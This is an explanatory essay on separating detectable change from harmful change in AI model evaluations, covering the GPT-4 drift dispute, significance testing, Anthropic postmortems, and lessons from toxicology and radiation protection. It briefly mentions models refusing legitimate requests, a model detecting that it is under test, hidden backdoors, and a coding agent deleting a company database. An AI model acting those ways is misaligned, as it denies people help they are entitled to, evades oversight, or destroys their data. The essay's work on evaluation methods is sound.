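# Telling harmful change from detectable change in AI evaluations

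## Detectable change and harmful change

An AI evaluation tests how an AI model behaves, such as how often it answers correctly or helps with requests it should refuse. Developers update their models often, and they usually use evaluations to compare a new version with an old one. The comparison can show that behaviour has changed, but the test data alone cannot show whether the change is harmful, because that depends on who relies on the model, what they use it for and how much worsening they can tolerate. A large change may harm nobody, while one too small for the test to detect may harm many people if enough of them use the model.

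### Was GPT-4 getting worse?

A public dispute in 2023 depended on this difference. GPT-4 is a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI released it in March 2023, and by early summer many users were convinced that it had declined. In July, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions, which OpenAI had kept available to developers, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They asked each version whether 500 numbers, including 17077, were prime, and told it to reason step by step. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. GPT-3.5, an older model, improved from 7.4% to 86.8%. News outlets ran headlines asking whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

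Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model could therefore score 100% by always answering "yes", or zero by always answering "no", without testing any divisors. So they made 500 composite numbers in the same range, each the product of two primes, and left out any with a factor below 30 so that the last digit would not reveal the answer. The March version called almost all of these prime as well, while the June version called almost all of them composite. On this reading, the update had reversed the model's default answer, and its ability to recognise primes was poor before and after. Even the long March replies tended to list the divisors to try and then give a verdict without trying them.

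Narayanan and Kapoor used this to draw a general distinction between capability, which is what a model can do, and behaviour, which is what it does in response to a given prompt. Models acquire capabilities mainly in pre-training, a long and costly process that developers do not repeat for a given model. Fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows, brings out some capabilities and suppresses others, and developers redo it regularly. Behaviour should therefore change between versions while capability stays roughly the same.

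Chen and colleagues revised their paper that October and used a balanced set of 1,000 numbers, half of them prime. GPT-4's score fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version called nearly every number composite, which scores about 50% on such a set. This fall is much smaller than the first one, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that all the versions were equally bad. Chen and colleagues drew their composites uniformly from 1,000 to 20,000, a range in which more than half of composites are even and only about one in twenty has no factor below 30. The March version probably recognised many of the easy composites and failed on the hard ones, which were the only kind that Narayanan and Kapoor used. Their objection therefore rules out the drop from 97.6% to 2.4% as a measure of ability, but the balanced test suggests that the replies no longer showed a crude but real ability to spot composites.

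In another task in the revised paper, Chen and colleagues asked the models to count happy numbers (numbers that eventually reach 1 when repeatedly replaced with the sum of the squares of their digits). Without an instruction to reason step by step, the March version scored 27.0% and the June version 32.0%. With the instruction, March rose to 83.6% and June only to 35.2%. On the original prime questions, the average reply had shrunk from 821 characters to about four. These results suggest that the June version had largely stopped writing out its reasoning, even when told to reason step by step. They don't show whether another prompt would have brought the reasoning back.

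In the coding test, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks that a computer cannot execute. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, 70% of the June programs passed, up from 52% for the earlier version. Whether the same replies count as a collapse or an improvement depends on the endpoint, which is the property an evaluation measures to learn about a harm. The change broke products that fed GPT-4's output straight into another program, but people who copied the code from a chat window got better code than before.

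Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that a change of behaviour can hurt users much as a lost capability would, since it breaks the prompts and workflows they have built up. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. Nobody in the dispute denied that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but they had no agreed account of what would make the change bad.

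### What an evaluation measures

*evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluation results, describes an evaluation as a fixed set of items that evaluators score to get a noisy estimate of some underlying quantity. In a safety evaluation, the items are prompts, and the quantity might be the model's rate of harmful replies over all prompts of that kind. A judge gives each reply a behaviour score, a number for one property such as harmfulness. The judge may be a person, a simpler classifying program or another language model. Automated evaluations often use a language model, according to the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

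In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use a typical set-up. They gave several models 313 harmful requests, including one for help writing an email that tricks people out of their banking details. A judge model scored each reply 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They counted a reply as harmful if it scored at least 0.75, which meant deciding what to call harm before making any comparison.

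Evaluators identify change by comparing an updated model with a reference version, called the baseline model. In the GPT-4 dispute, the March snapshot was the baseline.

The two versions will almost never score the same, even when nothing has changed. The evaluator uses only one of many possible sets of prompts, and language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. According to *evalci*, a gap of two percentage points on a benchmark of a few thousand items is often within the noise, and one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. When Chen and colleagues put opinion-poll questions to GPT-3.5, 27% of its opinions differed between the March and June versions. Two runs of the March version differed on 2.8%, and two runs of the June version on 7.0%, so chance alone was a poor explanation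 for the 27%.

A statistical test quantifies that comparison by assuming that both models have the same true rate of harmful replies and calculating how often chance would then produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. This probability is the p-value. If it falls below a threshold fixed in advance, usually 5%, the gap is statistically significant.

The word "significant" misleads people here. The American Statistical Association stated in its 2016 guidance, *The ASA Statement on p values*, that a p-value does not measure the size of an effect or the importance of a result. A tiny effect becomes statistically significant if the sample is large enough, and a serious effect may not be significant if the sample is small.

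In an invented example, an evaluator tests a baseline model and an updated model on separate random samples of 100,000 prompts each. The judge marks 2.0% of the baseline's replies as harmful and 2.3% of the updated model's. With samples of this size, chance typically produces gaps of about 0.065 percentage points (the standard error), so the observed gap of 0.3 points is about 4.6 standard errors (z ≈ 4.6). If the two true rates were equal, a gap at least that wide would turn up about four times in a million.

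A second evaluator can run only 500 prompts per model and finds 10 harmful replies from the baseline and 20 from the updated model. The rate has doubled, from 2% to 4%, but the standard error is about 1.08 points, so z is about 1.9, below the 1.96 required for significance at the 5% level. One more harmful reply from the updated model would have made the result significant.

It would be a mistake to report the second result as "no change", because its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.1 points to a rise of about four points. It would also be a mistake to report the first result as a safety failure because of its z-value of 4.6, which doesn't depend on how serious the harm is. The rise of 0.3 points means three more harmful replies per thousand prompts of this kind. A developer might reasonably accept that in exchange for better answers if the judge counts a brusque tone as harmful.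 But if the harmful replies are working instructions for a poison, three more per thousand is intolerable, and so was the baseline rate of twenty per thousand.

### Detection limit and harm threshold

An evaluation's detection limit is the smallest change it can reliably tell from noise. This limit depends on the test, and evaluators can lower it by using more prompts or a more precise measure. The harm threshold is the size or kind of change that evaluators treat as harmful. Expressed as a number, it is a margin, the largest worsening they will tolerate. Setting the threshold requires a judgement about consequences, which extra sampling cannot provide.

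The smallest change that can be detected depends heavily on the test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheap way to notice when a company alters a model that it serves online. The method repeatedly sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token (a word or piece of a word) in return, along with the probabilities that the model assigned to the likeliest candidates. It then checks whether the average log probabilities have changed. To compare methods, the researchers damaged models by known amounts, for instance by deleting a fraction of the weights (the numbers that make up a model). A test that compared whole replies to 25 prompts became reliable only when half the weights were deleted. A quiz of 100 algebra questions became reliable at about 6%, and the one-letter test at 0.1%. The one-letter test could also detect a single step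 of fine-tuning.

The one-letter test detects changes for about 14 cents a year per model, with hourly checks, but it gives no information about harm. A hidden backdoor and a new set of graphics chips both shift the probabilities, and Chauvin and colleagues do not try to tell them apart. A user who received an alarm would know that something had changed but would have to find out by other means whether the change was harmful.

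The harm threshold can be far below the rate of harmful replies that an ordinary safety test detects. When Angell and colleagues sampled one reply per request from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 1.6% of the 313 requests produced a harmful reply. With 10,000 replies per request, 74.0% produced at least one. Qwen2.5-7B also scored 1.6% with one reply per request but reached 63.9% with 10,000, so the single-reply test missed a difference between the models. Rare failures matter when a model is heavily used. At a million queries a day, a harmful reply with a probability of one in a million occurs about once a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make the same point about a model that gives only safe replies in a small trial but reveals dangerous information at some point over billions of requests.

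Since detection and harm can come apart, there are four possible situations.

| | The change is harmful | The change is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluation detects it | Evaluators have grounds to hold back or reverse the update | Evaluators raise a false alarm if they take detection for damage |
| The evaluation misses it | Damage reaches users behind a clean result | Nothing goes wrong, but the result looks just like a missed harm |

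GPT-4's formatting marks were a detected harm, at least for developers who ran its code automatically. The same update also brought a detected change that seems harmless and was probably intended. When Chen and colleagues asked 100 questions that the model was not supposed to answer, direct answers fell from 21.0% to 5.0%. Another change is harder to classify. GPT-4 went from answering 97.6% of opinion-poll questions to answering 22.1%, which is a defect for a researcher who studies models' opinions but may be welcome to someone who thinks a chatbot should not have opinions.

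Missed harms are the hardest to illustrate because someone has to discover them later by other means. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published two sets of examples. In August 2025 a fault began sending some requests to misconfigured servers. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Anthropic's coding tool in that period had at least one message sent to a misconfigured server. Users complained for weeks. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the company relied too much on noisy tests.

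The second set dates from spring 2026. Anthropic added an instruction telling Claude to keep its replies short, after several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. After complaints, the company ran a broader group of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the instruction four days after shipping it, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

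The same report describes an earlier change that went wrong in a different way. In March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning level in its coding tool to spare users long waits. Its tests had shown a slight loss of intelligence on most tasks, but the company judged the shorter waits worth it. Users disagreed, and Anthropic restored the old default a month later. Anthropic had detected the loss but set its threshold for harm too high.

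## How toxicology, radiation protection and other fields separate effect from damage

Regulators of chemicals had to separate detection from harm long before AI developers did. In 1958 the US Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which barred approval of any food additive found to cause cancer in humans or animals, at any dose. Chemists then learned to detect substances at parts per million and later at parts per billion, and the Food and Drug Administration used the clause against artificial sweeteners because of studies in rats. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on what AI policy can learn from environmental health regulation, describes the dispute that followed. Critics objected that the rats had received unrealistic doses and that the law ignored dose. Public health advocates replied that better methods were revealing harms that had always been there.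 Each side could be right about different substances, but the law gave regulators no way to tell which were which because it ignored dose.

### The definition of an adverse effect

Toxicologists call a harmful effect "adverse". Under the World Health Organization's definition, an adverse effect is a change in the form, physiology, growth, development, reproduction or life span of an organism, system or population that impairs its ability to function or to compensate for additional stress, or increases its susceptibility to other influences. EU law applies this wording to pesticides and biocides that may disrupt hormones, according to *Guidance for the identification of endocrine disruptors* (Andersson, Arena and colleagues, 2018).

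The conditions about stress and susceptibility cover damage that nobody can see yet. A rat that has lost some kidney tissue may seem healthy while it has plenty of water and fall ill only when the water runs short.

Under the EU criteria, a chemical that acts on hormones counts as an endocrine disruptor only if assessors also find an adverse effect and a biologically plausible link between the hormonal action and that effect. Berridge, Bucher and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling novel paradigms*, make the same separation for chemicals and drugs in general. They call a substance bioactive if it provokes a response in cells, tissues or organs. They treat whether the response can do harm, and whether some people are more sensitive to it than others, as separate questions.

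### From effect to adversity, step by step

*Guidance on the assessment of the biological relevance of data* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017) turned the definition into a procedure for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food risks. Assessors first consider whether the exposure caused the effect. They check whether the effect grows with the dose, whether the exposure came before it by a plausible interval, whether a known mechanism could produce it, and whether a third factor could explain both the exposure and the effect.

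Toxicologists then ask what kind of effect it is. A response is homeostatic if it keeps something the body regulates, such as temperature or blood sugar, within its normal range. Other adaptive responses go outside the normal range but still let the organism live with the new substance without losing function. For example, rodents on a high-fibre diet grow a larger caecum, the pouch where their gut ferments plant matter, and toxicologists do not count this as damage. A change is less likely to count as damage if it occurs in isolation, with no diseased tissue alongside it. An effect can also be beneficial, such as fewer colds.

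Liver enzymes are a harder case. The liver uses enzymes to break down foreign chemicals, and repeated exposure to some of these chemicals makes its cells produce more enzyme. The animal then clears the chemical faster, so toxicologists may not regard the response as adverse in itself. But Hardy and colleagues list it among the adaptive responses that can leave the normal range and eventually become adverse. The extra enzyme can also alter the toxicity of other substances. An animal may be no worse off after exposure to the first chemical alone, but then be poisoned by a dose of a second that it would otherwise have survived. The WHO definition covers this under susceptibility to other influences, but measuring the enzyme alone cannot show whether the change is adverse. Hardy and colleagues leave that to case-by-case judgement.

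Many laboratory measurements are neither harmful nor harmless in themselves, so assessors ask whether the measured change leads to harm. To answer this, toxicologists draw up adverse outcome pathways, which are chains of events that run from a first chemical reaction to an illness. Cadmium, for example, damages the kidneys, and an early sign is a small protein in the urine called β2-microglobulin. EFSA chose a level of 300 micrograms per gram of creatinine (a waste product used to correct for how dilute the urine is) because people above it tended to lose kidney function faster and die sooner. Above 1,000 micrograms per gram, the damage is probably irreversible.

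The last question is how large a change must be to matter. Some pesticides thin the shells of birds' eggs, and EFSA set the threshold for concern at 18% thinning because more eggs begin to crack at that level. Thinning can be measured well below it. Where no such threshold is known, assessors can compare the effect with background variability, which is how much the measure varies when nothing that matters has changed.

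Hardy and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on two doses of a chemical. Animals on the lower dose differed significantly from the control group, but their average was within the range seen in untreated animals in earlier studies. The control group happened to be at the low end of that range. If its animals also varied less than usual by chance, a repeat of the experiment would probably show no significant difference at the lower dose, and only the higher dose would count as having an effect.

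Using earlier data this way also carries a risk. Individuals vary more than group averages do, as Hardy and colleagues acknowledge in passing, so a shift that is small compared with the differences between individuals may still be large for a population.

### Why a weak study gives a reassuring answer

Toxicologists have traditionally summarised a study by the doses at which they did and did not see effects. In an invented example, four groups of rats receive 0, 10, 30 and 100 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight. Nothing changes at 10. At 30 the liver makes more enzyme but the animals are otherwise well, and at 100 liver cells die. The no-observed-effect level (NOEL), the highest tested dose without any effect, is 10. The no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose without an adverse effect, is 30. The lowest-observed-adverse-effect level (LOAEL) is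 100. If harm begins at a particular dose, that dose lies between 30 and 100.

The word "observed" matters because a small study can easily miss a real injury. Suppose the top dose injures the liver in 30% of rats of this kind, and untreated rats never have the injury. With 10 rats per group, a standard test (Fisher's exact test, one-sided, at the 5% level) gives a significant result only if at least four treated rats are injured. About 65% of such studies would find fewer than four, and a toxicologist who relied on the test alone would then report the top dose as having no adverse effect. With 50 rats per group, five injured rats are enough for significance, and only about 2 in 10,000 studies would miss the effect.

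Smaller, cheaper studies tend to produce higher "safe" doses, because the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) depends partly on what the experiment can detect. Three injured rats out of ten, against none in the control group, would worry most pathologists even if the difference were not statistically significant. Hardy and colleagues warn against treating a lack of significance as the sole reason to conclude that there was no effect. They add that weak studies can exaggerate real effects or report spurious ones. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) now prefers the benchmark dose, which assessors estimate from the whole dose-response curve.

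An AI evaluator who reports "no significant regression" after a few hundred prompts has in effect found a no-observed-adverse-effect level for the update. Testing with fewer prompts would have made that result more likely.

### Radiation: change, damage, harm and detriment

Radiation protection uses separate terms for change, damage and harm, each narrower than the last. Ionising radiation can knock electrons out of atoms, so it changes some molecules in any tissue it crosses. The European Nuclear Society's glossary entry *radiation damage biological* limits damage to disadvantageous changes in biological properties. The entry *isikukahjustus* in Sõnaveeb, an Estonian terminology database, limits harm to deleterious effects that clinicians can observe in people or their descendants. On this scale, a DNA break that the cell repairs is a change, a mutated cell is damage, and a tumour is harm.

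Detriment is a measure for a whole group. ICRPaedia's *Detriment* gives several versions of the definition from the International Commission on Radiological Protection, which recommends dose limits worldwide. Until recently it was the total harm to the health of an exposed group and its descendants, and the current entry describes a way to quantify the harm from low-level exposure. In outline, detriment is an expected value:

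$$D = \sum_i p_i\, s_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the exposure causes outcome $i$, and $s_i$ is the severity of that outcome.

ICRP's *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1991) estimated a 5.0% probability of fatal cancer for each sievert (the unit of dose, adjusted for biological effect) that the general population receives at low doses. It added 1.0 percentage point for non-fatal cancer and 1.3 for severe hereditary effects, for a total of 7.3%. Non-fatal cancers counted for more if their type was more often fatal, with weights from about 0.01 for skin cancer to 0.99 for leukaemia.

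The severity weights come from knowledge of the diseases, not from radiation measurements. Breckow (2020), in *Do we really need the "detriment" for radiation protection?*, questions whether protection needs such a subtle weighting. *Impact of updating the non-radiation parameters in the ICRP 103 detriment model* notes that as diagnosis and treatment improve, the detriment from a given dose can change even if the number of cancers it causes does not.

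### Effects with a threshold and effects without one

In its 2007 recommendations, the ICRP divides most health effects of radiation into two kinds. Deterministic effects are tissue injuries that appear only above a threshold dose, when radiation kills or disables enough cells. Stochastic effects are cancers and heritable diseases, which can start from mutations and become more probable as the dose rises. Under the linear no-threshold model, the ICRP assumes that below about 100 millisieverts a year the added probability is proportional to the added dose, however small the dose.

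Even the thresholds for tissue injury are partly conventions. *ICRP Publication 118* (Stewart, Akleyev and colleagues, 2012) sets them at the dose that produces the injury in 1% of cases.

For stochastic effects, the ICRP concedes that the model allows no clear line between safe and dangerous. Suppose that each of a million people receives one millisievert. At the 1990 rate of 5% per sievert, this would cause about 50 fatal cancers. Roughly 200,000 of the million would die of cancer anyway, and chance alone could move that number by several hundred, so no study of these people could detect the 50 deaths the model predicts. Regulators who accept the model therefore have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the ICRP says that this takes value judgements as well as science.

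The choice of model is disputed. According to *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2021 rejected petitions to abandon the linear model, filed by people who held that low doses might even be beneficial. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to reconsider the model and adopt fixed limits. The essay says the order cited no new evidence. If so, regulators could reclassify the same exposure from a small risk to no risk by changing a default assumption, without any new measurement.

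The 1990 recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) show how a detection limit can be treated as a harm threshold. Among children exposed in the womb at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, intelligence scores fell with dose, by about 30 points per sievert for exposure between the eighth and fifteenth weeks after conception. The ICRP assumed that the fall was proportional to dose, but classed the effect as deterministic, with a threshold that probably depended only on the smallest fall a clinician could recognise. At 0.1 sievert, which implies a fall of three points, it expected no detectable change in the general distribution of scores.

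A three-point difference is well within the ordinary variation between children. But if every child's score falls by three points on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the share scoring below 70 rises from 2.3% to 3.6%. That is an extra 13,000 children in every million, and a doctor could not identify any of them as harmed by radiation.

### Harmful and substantiated

The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP) recommends limits on exposure to weaker kinds of radiation, including the fields from power lines and mobile phones. Its *Principles for Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection* (2020) defines a biological effect as any biological, physical or chemical change in a living system. Repair and feedback mechanisms compensate for many such changes, but ill health may follow when exposure overwhelms or exhausts these mechanisms. The limits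 are meant to prevent ill health. For example, some people near strong pulsed fields hear clicks or buzzing because soft tissue in the head warms, expands and sends a pressure wave to the inner ear. ICNIRP does not count annoyance from these sounds as an adverse effect, though it accepts that annoyance can sometimes harm well-being.

An effect must also be substantiated before it can influence a limit. ICNIRP's *Guidelines for Limiting Exposure to Electromagnetic Fields (100 kHz to 300 GHz)* (2020) requires the evidence to be independently verified, of sufficient scientific quality and consistent with current scientific understanding. Experiments need a sham-exposed group, which goes through the same procedure with the field switched off. ICNIRP then finds the lowest exposure known to cause the harm and sets the limit below it by a reduction factor, to allow for uncertainty and for differences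 between people.

This strictness helps keep limits from being based on chance results. According to Berridge and colleagues, a standard animal study can involve more than 40 tissues, 5 to 10 organ weights and 10 to 20 blood measures. If a chemical does nothing and a researcher tests 20 independent measures at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant.

The drawback is that early signs count for little. A new kind of harm will usually appear first in one unexpected study, which nobody has replicated and which may not fit current understanding. Around 1961, toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont noticed that low doses of PFAS, the "forever chemicals" later used in raincoats and food packaging, seemed to enlarge the livers of rats. An enlarged liver in a rat can be an adaptive response, so a careful assessor might reasonably have waited for more data.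 According to *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, the company later found links to birth defects and prostate cancer and suppressed the evidence. Independent scientists could not verify the results because they had never seen them.

ICNIRP may relax its requirements and act early when other knowledge, such as an understood mechanism, gives good reason to expect harm. This helps with heat, because physiologists know how much warming injures tissue, but it would not help much with a new chemical whose mechanism is unknown.

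Air pollution specialists have begun to count earlier signs as adverse effects. In 2000 the American Thoracic Society, a body of lung specialists, defined adverse respiratory effects as "medically significant physiologic or pathologic changes". Faustini and Davoli (2020), in *Attributable Risk to Assess the Health Impact of Air Pollution*, describe a later definition that includes signs without symptoms, such as altered biomarkers and reduced function. They also argue that a weak effect is an important public health problem when almost everyone breathes the pollutant. A rise of 10 micrograms per cubic metre in coarse particles is associated with only a 0.44% rise in deaths over the next two days, but whole cities are exposed.

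Structural engineers count a change in a bridge's materials, geometry or supports as damage only if it impairs the bridge's performance, now or in future. Bridges vibrate at slightly different frequencies in hot and cold weather, so an engineer who detects a shift in frequency has to rule out the weather before calling it damage.

### What carries over to AI

To apply any of this to AI, evaluators have to decide what corresponds to the organism. They could treat the update as the exposure and the model as the organism, or the model as the exposure and people as the organism. This choice changes the meaning of everything else in the comparison.

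| Toxicology | An update acts on a model | A model acts on people |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Amount of retraining, or strength of an added instruction | Hours of use, number of replies, number of users |
| Organism | The updated model | Users, and others whom their actions affect |
| Control group | The baseline model, given the same prompts | Similar people who use the old version or none |
| Recovery | The developer restores the baseline model | People regain what they lost once exposure stops |

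Most evaluations measure the model, but the harms they are meant to prevent happen to people. A model that begins to give accurate instructions for a poison has lost no function, and the change would look beneficial if we treated the model as the organism. EFSA faces a mild version of this problem with feed additives that make chickens grow faster, which Hardy and colleagues note benefits the farmer but not the chicken.

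An effect can also shrink or grow between the individual and the population. Fish lay many more eggs than can survive, so a small drop in fertility may leave the fish population unchanged. The three-point fall in intelligence scores, by contrast, matters more for a population than for one person. For AI, a visible drop in a model's score may not harm users if they check its answers, while rare dangerous replies add up with heavy use.

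With that caution, the idea of an adaptive response is useful here. GPT-4's new reluctance to answer questions it was not supposed to answer looks adaptive, since it reduced a risk without obvious loss to legitimate users. But GPT-4 also began refusing most opinion questions. Although nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the same training caused both changes, the pattern resembles the liver's extra enzymes, in that a response to one threat may also affect things that posed no threat. Evaluators would have to test harmless requests as well as harmful ones to see this.

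Dose is harder to define. Chauvin and colleagues came close to a dose series when they deleted known fractions of a model's weights and recorded which tests detected the change. Ordinary updates have no such scale. Developers change training data, instructions and settings together, and the size of the intervention is a poor guide to the size of the effect. Anthropic's instruction to keep replies short, for example, was enough to lower a test score. For human exposure, duration and intensity are not always interchangeable. According to ICNIRP, a short exposure at high intensity in many cases has much the same effect as a long one at low intensity, but for static and low-frequency fields intensity matters most. Evaluators therefore can't assume that an hour a day with a chatbot for a year has the same effect as the same 365 hours within a month.

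Of these fields' methods, control groups transfer best to AI evaluations, at least when the model itself is being studied. An evaluator can give identical prompts to the new model and an exact copy of the old one as often as the budget allows, while a toxicologist has to compare different rats that may not be alike. Studies of effects on people lose this advantage, because people choose which systems they use and often switch to a new version all at once.

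Hardy and colleagues stress that an adverse effect can be reversible. For example, a chemical may stop sperm production, which resumes after the exposure ends. A developer who has kept the old version of a model can restore it completely, which no doctor can do for a patient. But restoring the model does not recover a user's lost work or take back dangerous information that someone has copied.

The WHO definition's clause on additional stress may be the most practical idea for AI evaluators to borrow. Claude compensated for Anthropic's server fault by recovering from isolated mistakes, which helped to hide the fault, much as the healthy part of a kidney hides the loss of the rest. Evaluators could look for a reduced capacity to compensate by making the test harder, with longer tasks or several errors at once, and comparing how well the two versions perform.

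The comparison has other weaknesses. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* concedes that the list of chemicals is reasonably finite and the physics of radiation stable, while new AI models keep appearing and a minor adjustment can change how safe one is. A careful study of one model version may be out of date within months, whereas a careful study of cadmium is still useful decades later. AI evaluation also lacks an equivalent of toxicology's long records of untreated animals of the same strain, from which to take a normal range. Limits on systems that produce text raise questions of free expression that limits on solvents do not. An AI model may also be able to detect that it is being tested, which a chemical cannot do.

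### Harm at low exposure

The same essay argues that some AI harms will accumulate at low doses, as those of PFAS did, and that the people harmed will be almost impossible to identify individually. Its main example is an automated hiring system that ranks certain candidates slightly lower every time. The harm builds up over many applications and is much less visible than an outright rejection, which someone can observe and challenge.

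Suppose, for example, that a candidate has a 5% chance of an interview from each application, and ranking software cuts it to 4%. The chance of getting no interviews from 20 applications then rises from 36% to 44%. Nobody could trace any single rejection to the software, and an audit of a few hundred decisions would probably miss the one-percentage-point drop.

This arithmetic supports the claim that small effects can add up, but the essay gives no measured relation between exposure to AI and harm, and "accumulate" could mean two things. Small probabilities add up over a large population even if each person meets the system once, as in the example of a million people and one millisievert. Evaluators can estimate that total if they know the rate per use. PFAS are worse because they persist in the blood, so each person's burden grows. The equivalent for AI would be something that builds up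 in a user over months, such as dependence or the loss of a skill. Repeated lower rankings may also add up for one person if employers use the same software.

An evaluation that sends separate prompts to a model cannot show whether effects build up in a person who uses it. Showing that would require records of who used which system and for how long, and a comparison with similar people who did not use the system.

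## Naming the harm and the path that leads to it

Before evaluators choose any prompts, they have to state who could be hurt, in what way and how badly. "The updated model may be less safe" is too vague to test. A specific version would be "People with chest pain may stay at home because the model reassured them, and some may die." The endpoint would then be how often the model wrongly reassures people who describe the symptoms of a heart attack.

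Hardy and colleagues prescribe the same order of work for EFSA. Assessors first agree on the question with the officials who will use the answer, because the question determines which data are relevant. Once they accept an endpoint as relevant, every study of it is relevant too, including those that found no effect.

AI evaluators often leave severity out. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, standard sets of test items for comparing models. About 79% relied mainly or wholly on a binary result such as harmful or harmless, so an insult and a recipe for nerve gas can each count as one failure. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

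### From a changed tendency to an injury

Toxicology's adverse outcome pathways offer a template for connecting an endpoint to a harm. *ToxReason* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that ends in fatty liver. A chemical activates the glucocorticoid receptor, a protein that responds to stress hormones. Certain enzymes then become less active, so the cells burn less fatty acid and fat builds up in the liver.

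Toxicologists can assess a chemical's harm before an organ such as the liver becomes diseased. According to Hardy and colleagues, an early event matters to the extent that it is closely linked to the adverse outcome. For example, if a chemical lowers animals' birth weight, assessors check whether fewer of the young survive. If survival is unaffected, the lower weight may not matter.

For an AI model that gives advice, the path to harm could start with a changed tendency that leads the model to produce a harmful output. A user could then receive that output and act on it, causing an injury.

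| Event | Chest-pain example | Evidence needed | Do evaluations usually test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered tendency | The updated model reassures people more readily | Many replies from both versions to the same prompts | Yes |
| Harmful output | It tells someone with signs of a heart attack to rest at home | Grades from doctors, or from a judge that doctors have checked | Yes, often with an automated judge alone |
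| Receipt | A person with those symptoms asks and reads the reply | Records of what people ask, and how often | Rarely |
| Action | The person stays at home instead of calling an ambulance | A comparison with similar people who received a different reply | Rarely |
| Injury | The heart suffers damage that prompt treatment would have prevented | Medical records, or known effects of delay | Hardly ever |

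Events that an evaluation doesn't test can greatly change how much harm an update does. Suppose 1,000 people with chest pain consult a chatbot, and an update raises the rate of wrong reassurance from 1% to 4%, adding 30 wrong replies. If half of the people who get a wrong reply stay at home when they would otherwise have sought help, and the delay injures one in ten of those, the update injures 1.5 more people per thousand. If only one in fifty stays at home, it injures 0.06 more per thousand. The evaluation would show the same three-point rise in both cases.

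Yu and colleagues show how much the frequency of requests alone can matter. They multiply the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% for sexual content, so it failed about seven times as often on sexual content. But requests about self-harm made up only 0.05% of real use, against 5.93% for sexual content. The formula gives about one answered self-harm request in 90,000 and nine answered sexual requests in 1,000, a difference of about 800 times. The paper prints a lower result for sexual content, which does not follow from its formula. Neither number includes severity, and a single reply about self-harm could lead to a death.

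Evidence about action has to come from people. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three kinds of evidence about misbehaving models. Behavioural evidence shows how often a model produces certain outputs in a given setting. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has an effect that matters for safety. If that effect is on people, researchers normally have to study people. Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour happens. Functional evidence is feasible to collect. Researchers have already run controlled studies of how recommendation algorithms influence users, and have measured how people's opinions shift in response to long conversations with chatbots.

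The path to harm is shorter when a model takes actions itself. A coding agent can delete a company's database without a user first reading and following bad advice. Evaluators can watch the whole sequence in a copy of the company's system, so they mainly have to estimate how often it would happen in real use.

### Sorting a rise in refusals

If an updated model refuses more requests than the baseline, the refusal rate does not show whether the change is neutral, adaptive, adverse or beneficial. That depends on who is asking and what happens to them afterwards.

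The change is neutral if nobody is better or worse off, as when the model declines questions that it used to answer with "I don't know". It is adaptive if conditions have changed and the model stays as useful and as safe as before, for example, if users began sharing a new trick for extracting dangerous instructions and the update blocked only that trick. It is beneficial if fewer people come to harm than before. It is adverse if it denies help to people who legitimately need it, such as a nurse who asks what dose of a drug is lethal in order to avoid giving that dose.

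One update can do several of these things at once. In another invented example, 50 of every 10,000 requests are harmful. The update raises refusals of harmful requests from 80% to 90% and refusals of legitimate ones from 1% to 3%, so it refuses five more harmful requests and 199 more legitimate ones. Most of us would accept that trade if the five requests were for help making a nerve agent. But if they were for insults, and some of the 199 came from patients asking about an overdose, the update probably did more harm than good.

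Claims of benefit also need stronger evidence than evaluators usually collect. EFSA often relies on animal or laboratory studies to identify harm, but it requires studies in people before it accepts that a food improves human health. A refusal shows that the model did not help, but it may not prevent harm, because the user may rephrase the request or find the same information elsewhere.

Averaging several safety benchmarks hides this trade-off. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 models on eight benchmarks and analysed the results with a method from human exams. Item response theory assumes that the chance of passing an item depends on the test-taker's ability and on two properties of the item:

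$$P(\text{model } m \text{ passes item } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_m - b_j)}}$$

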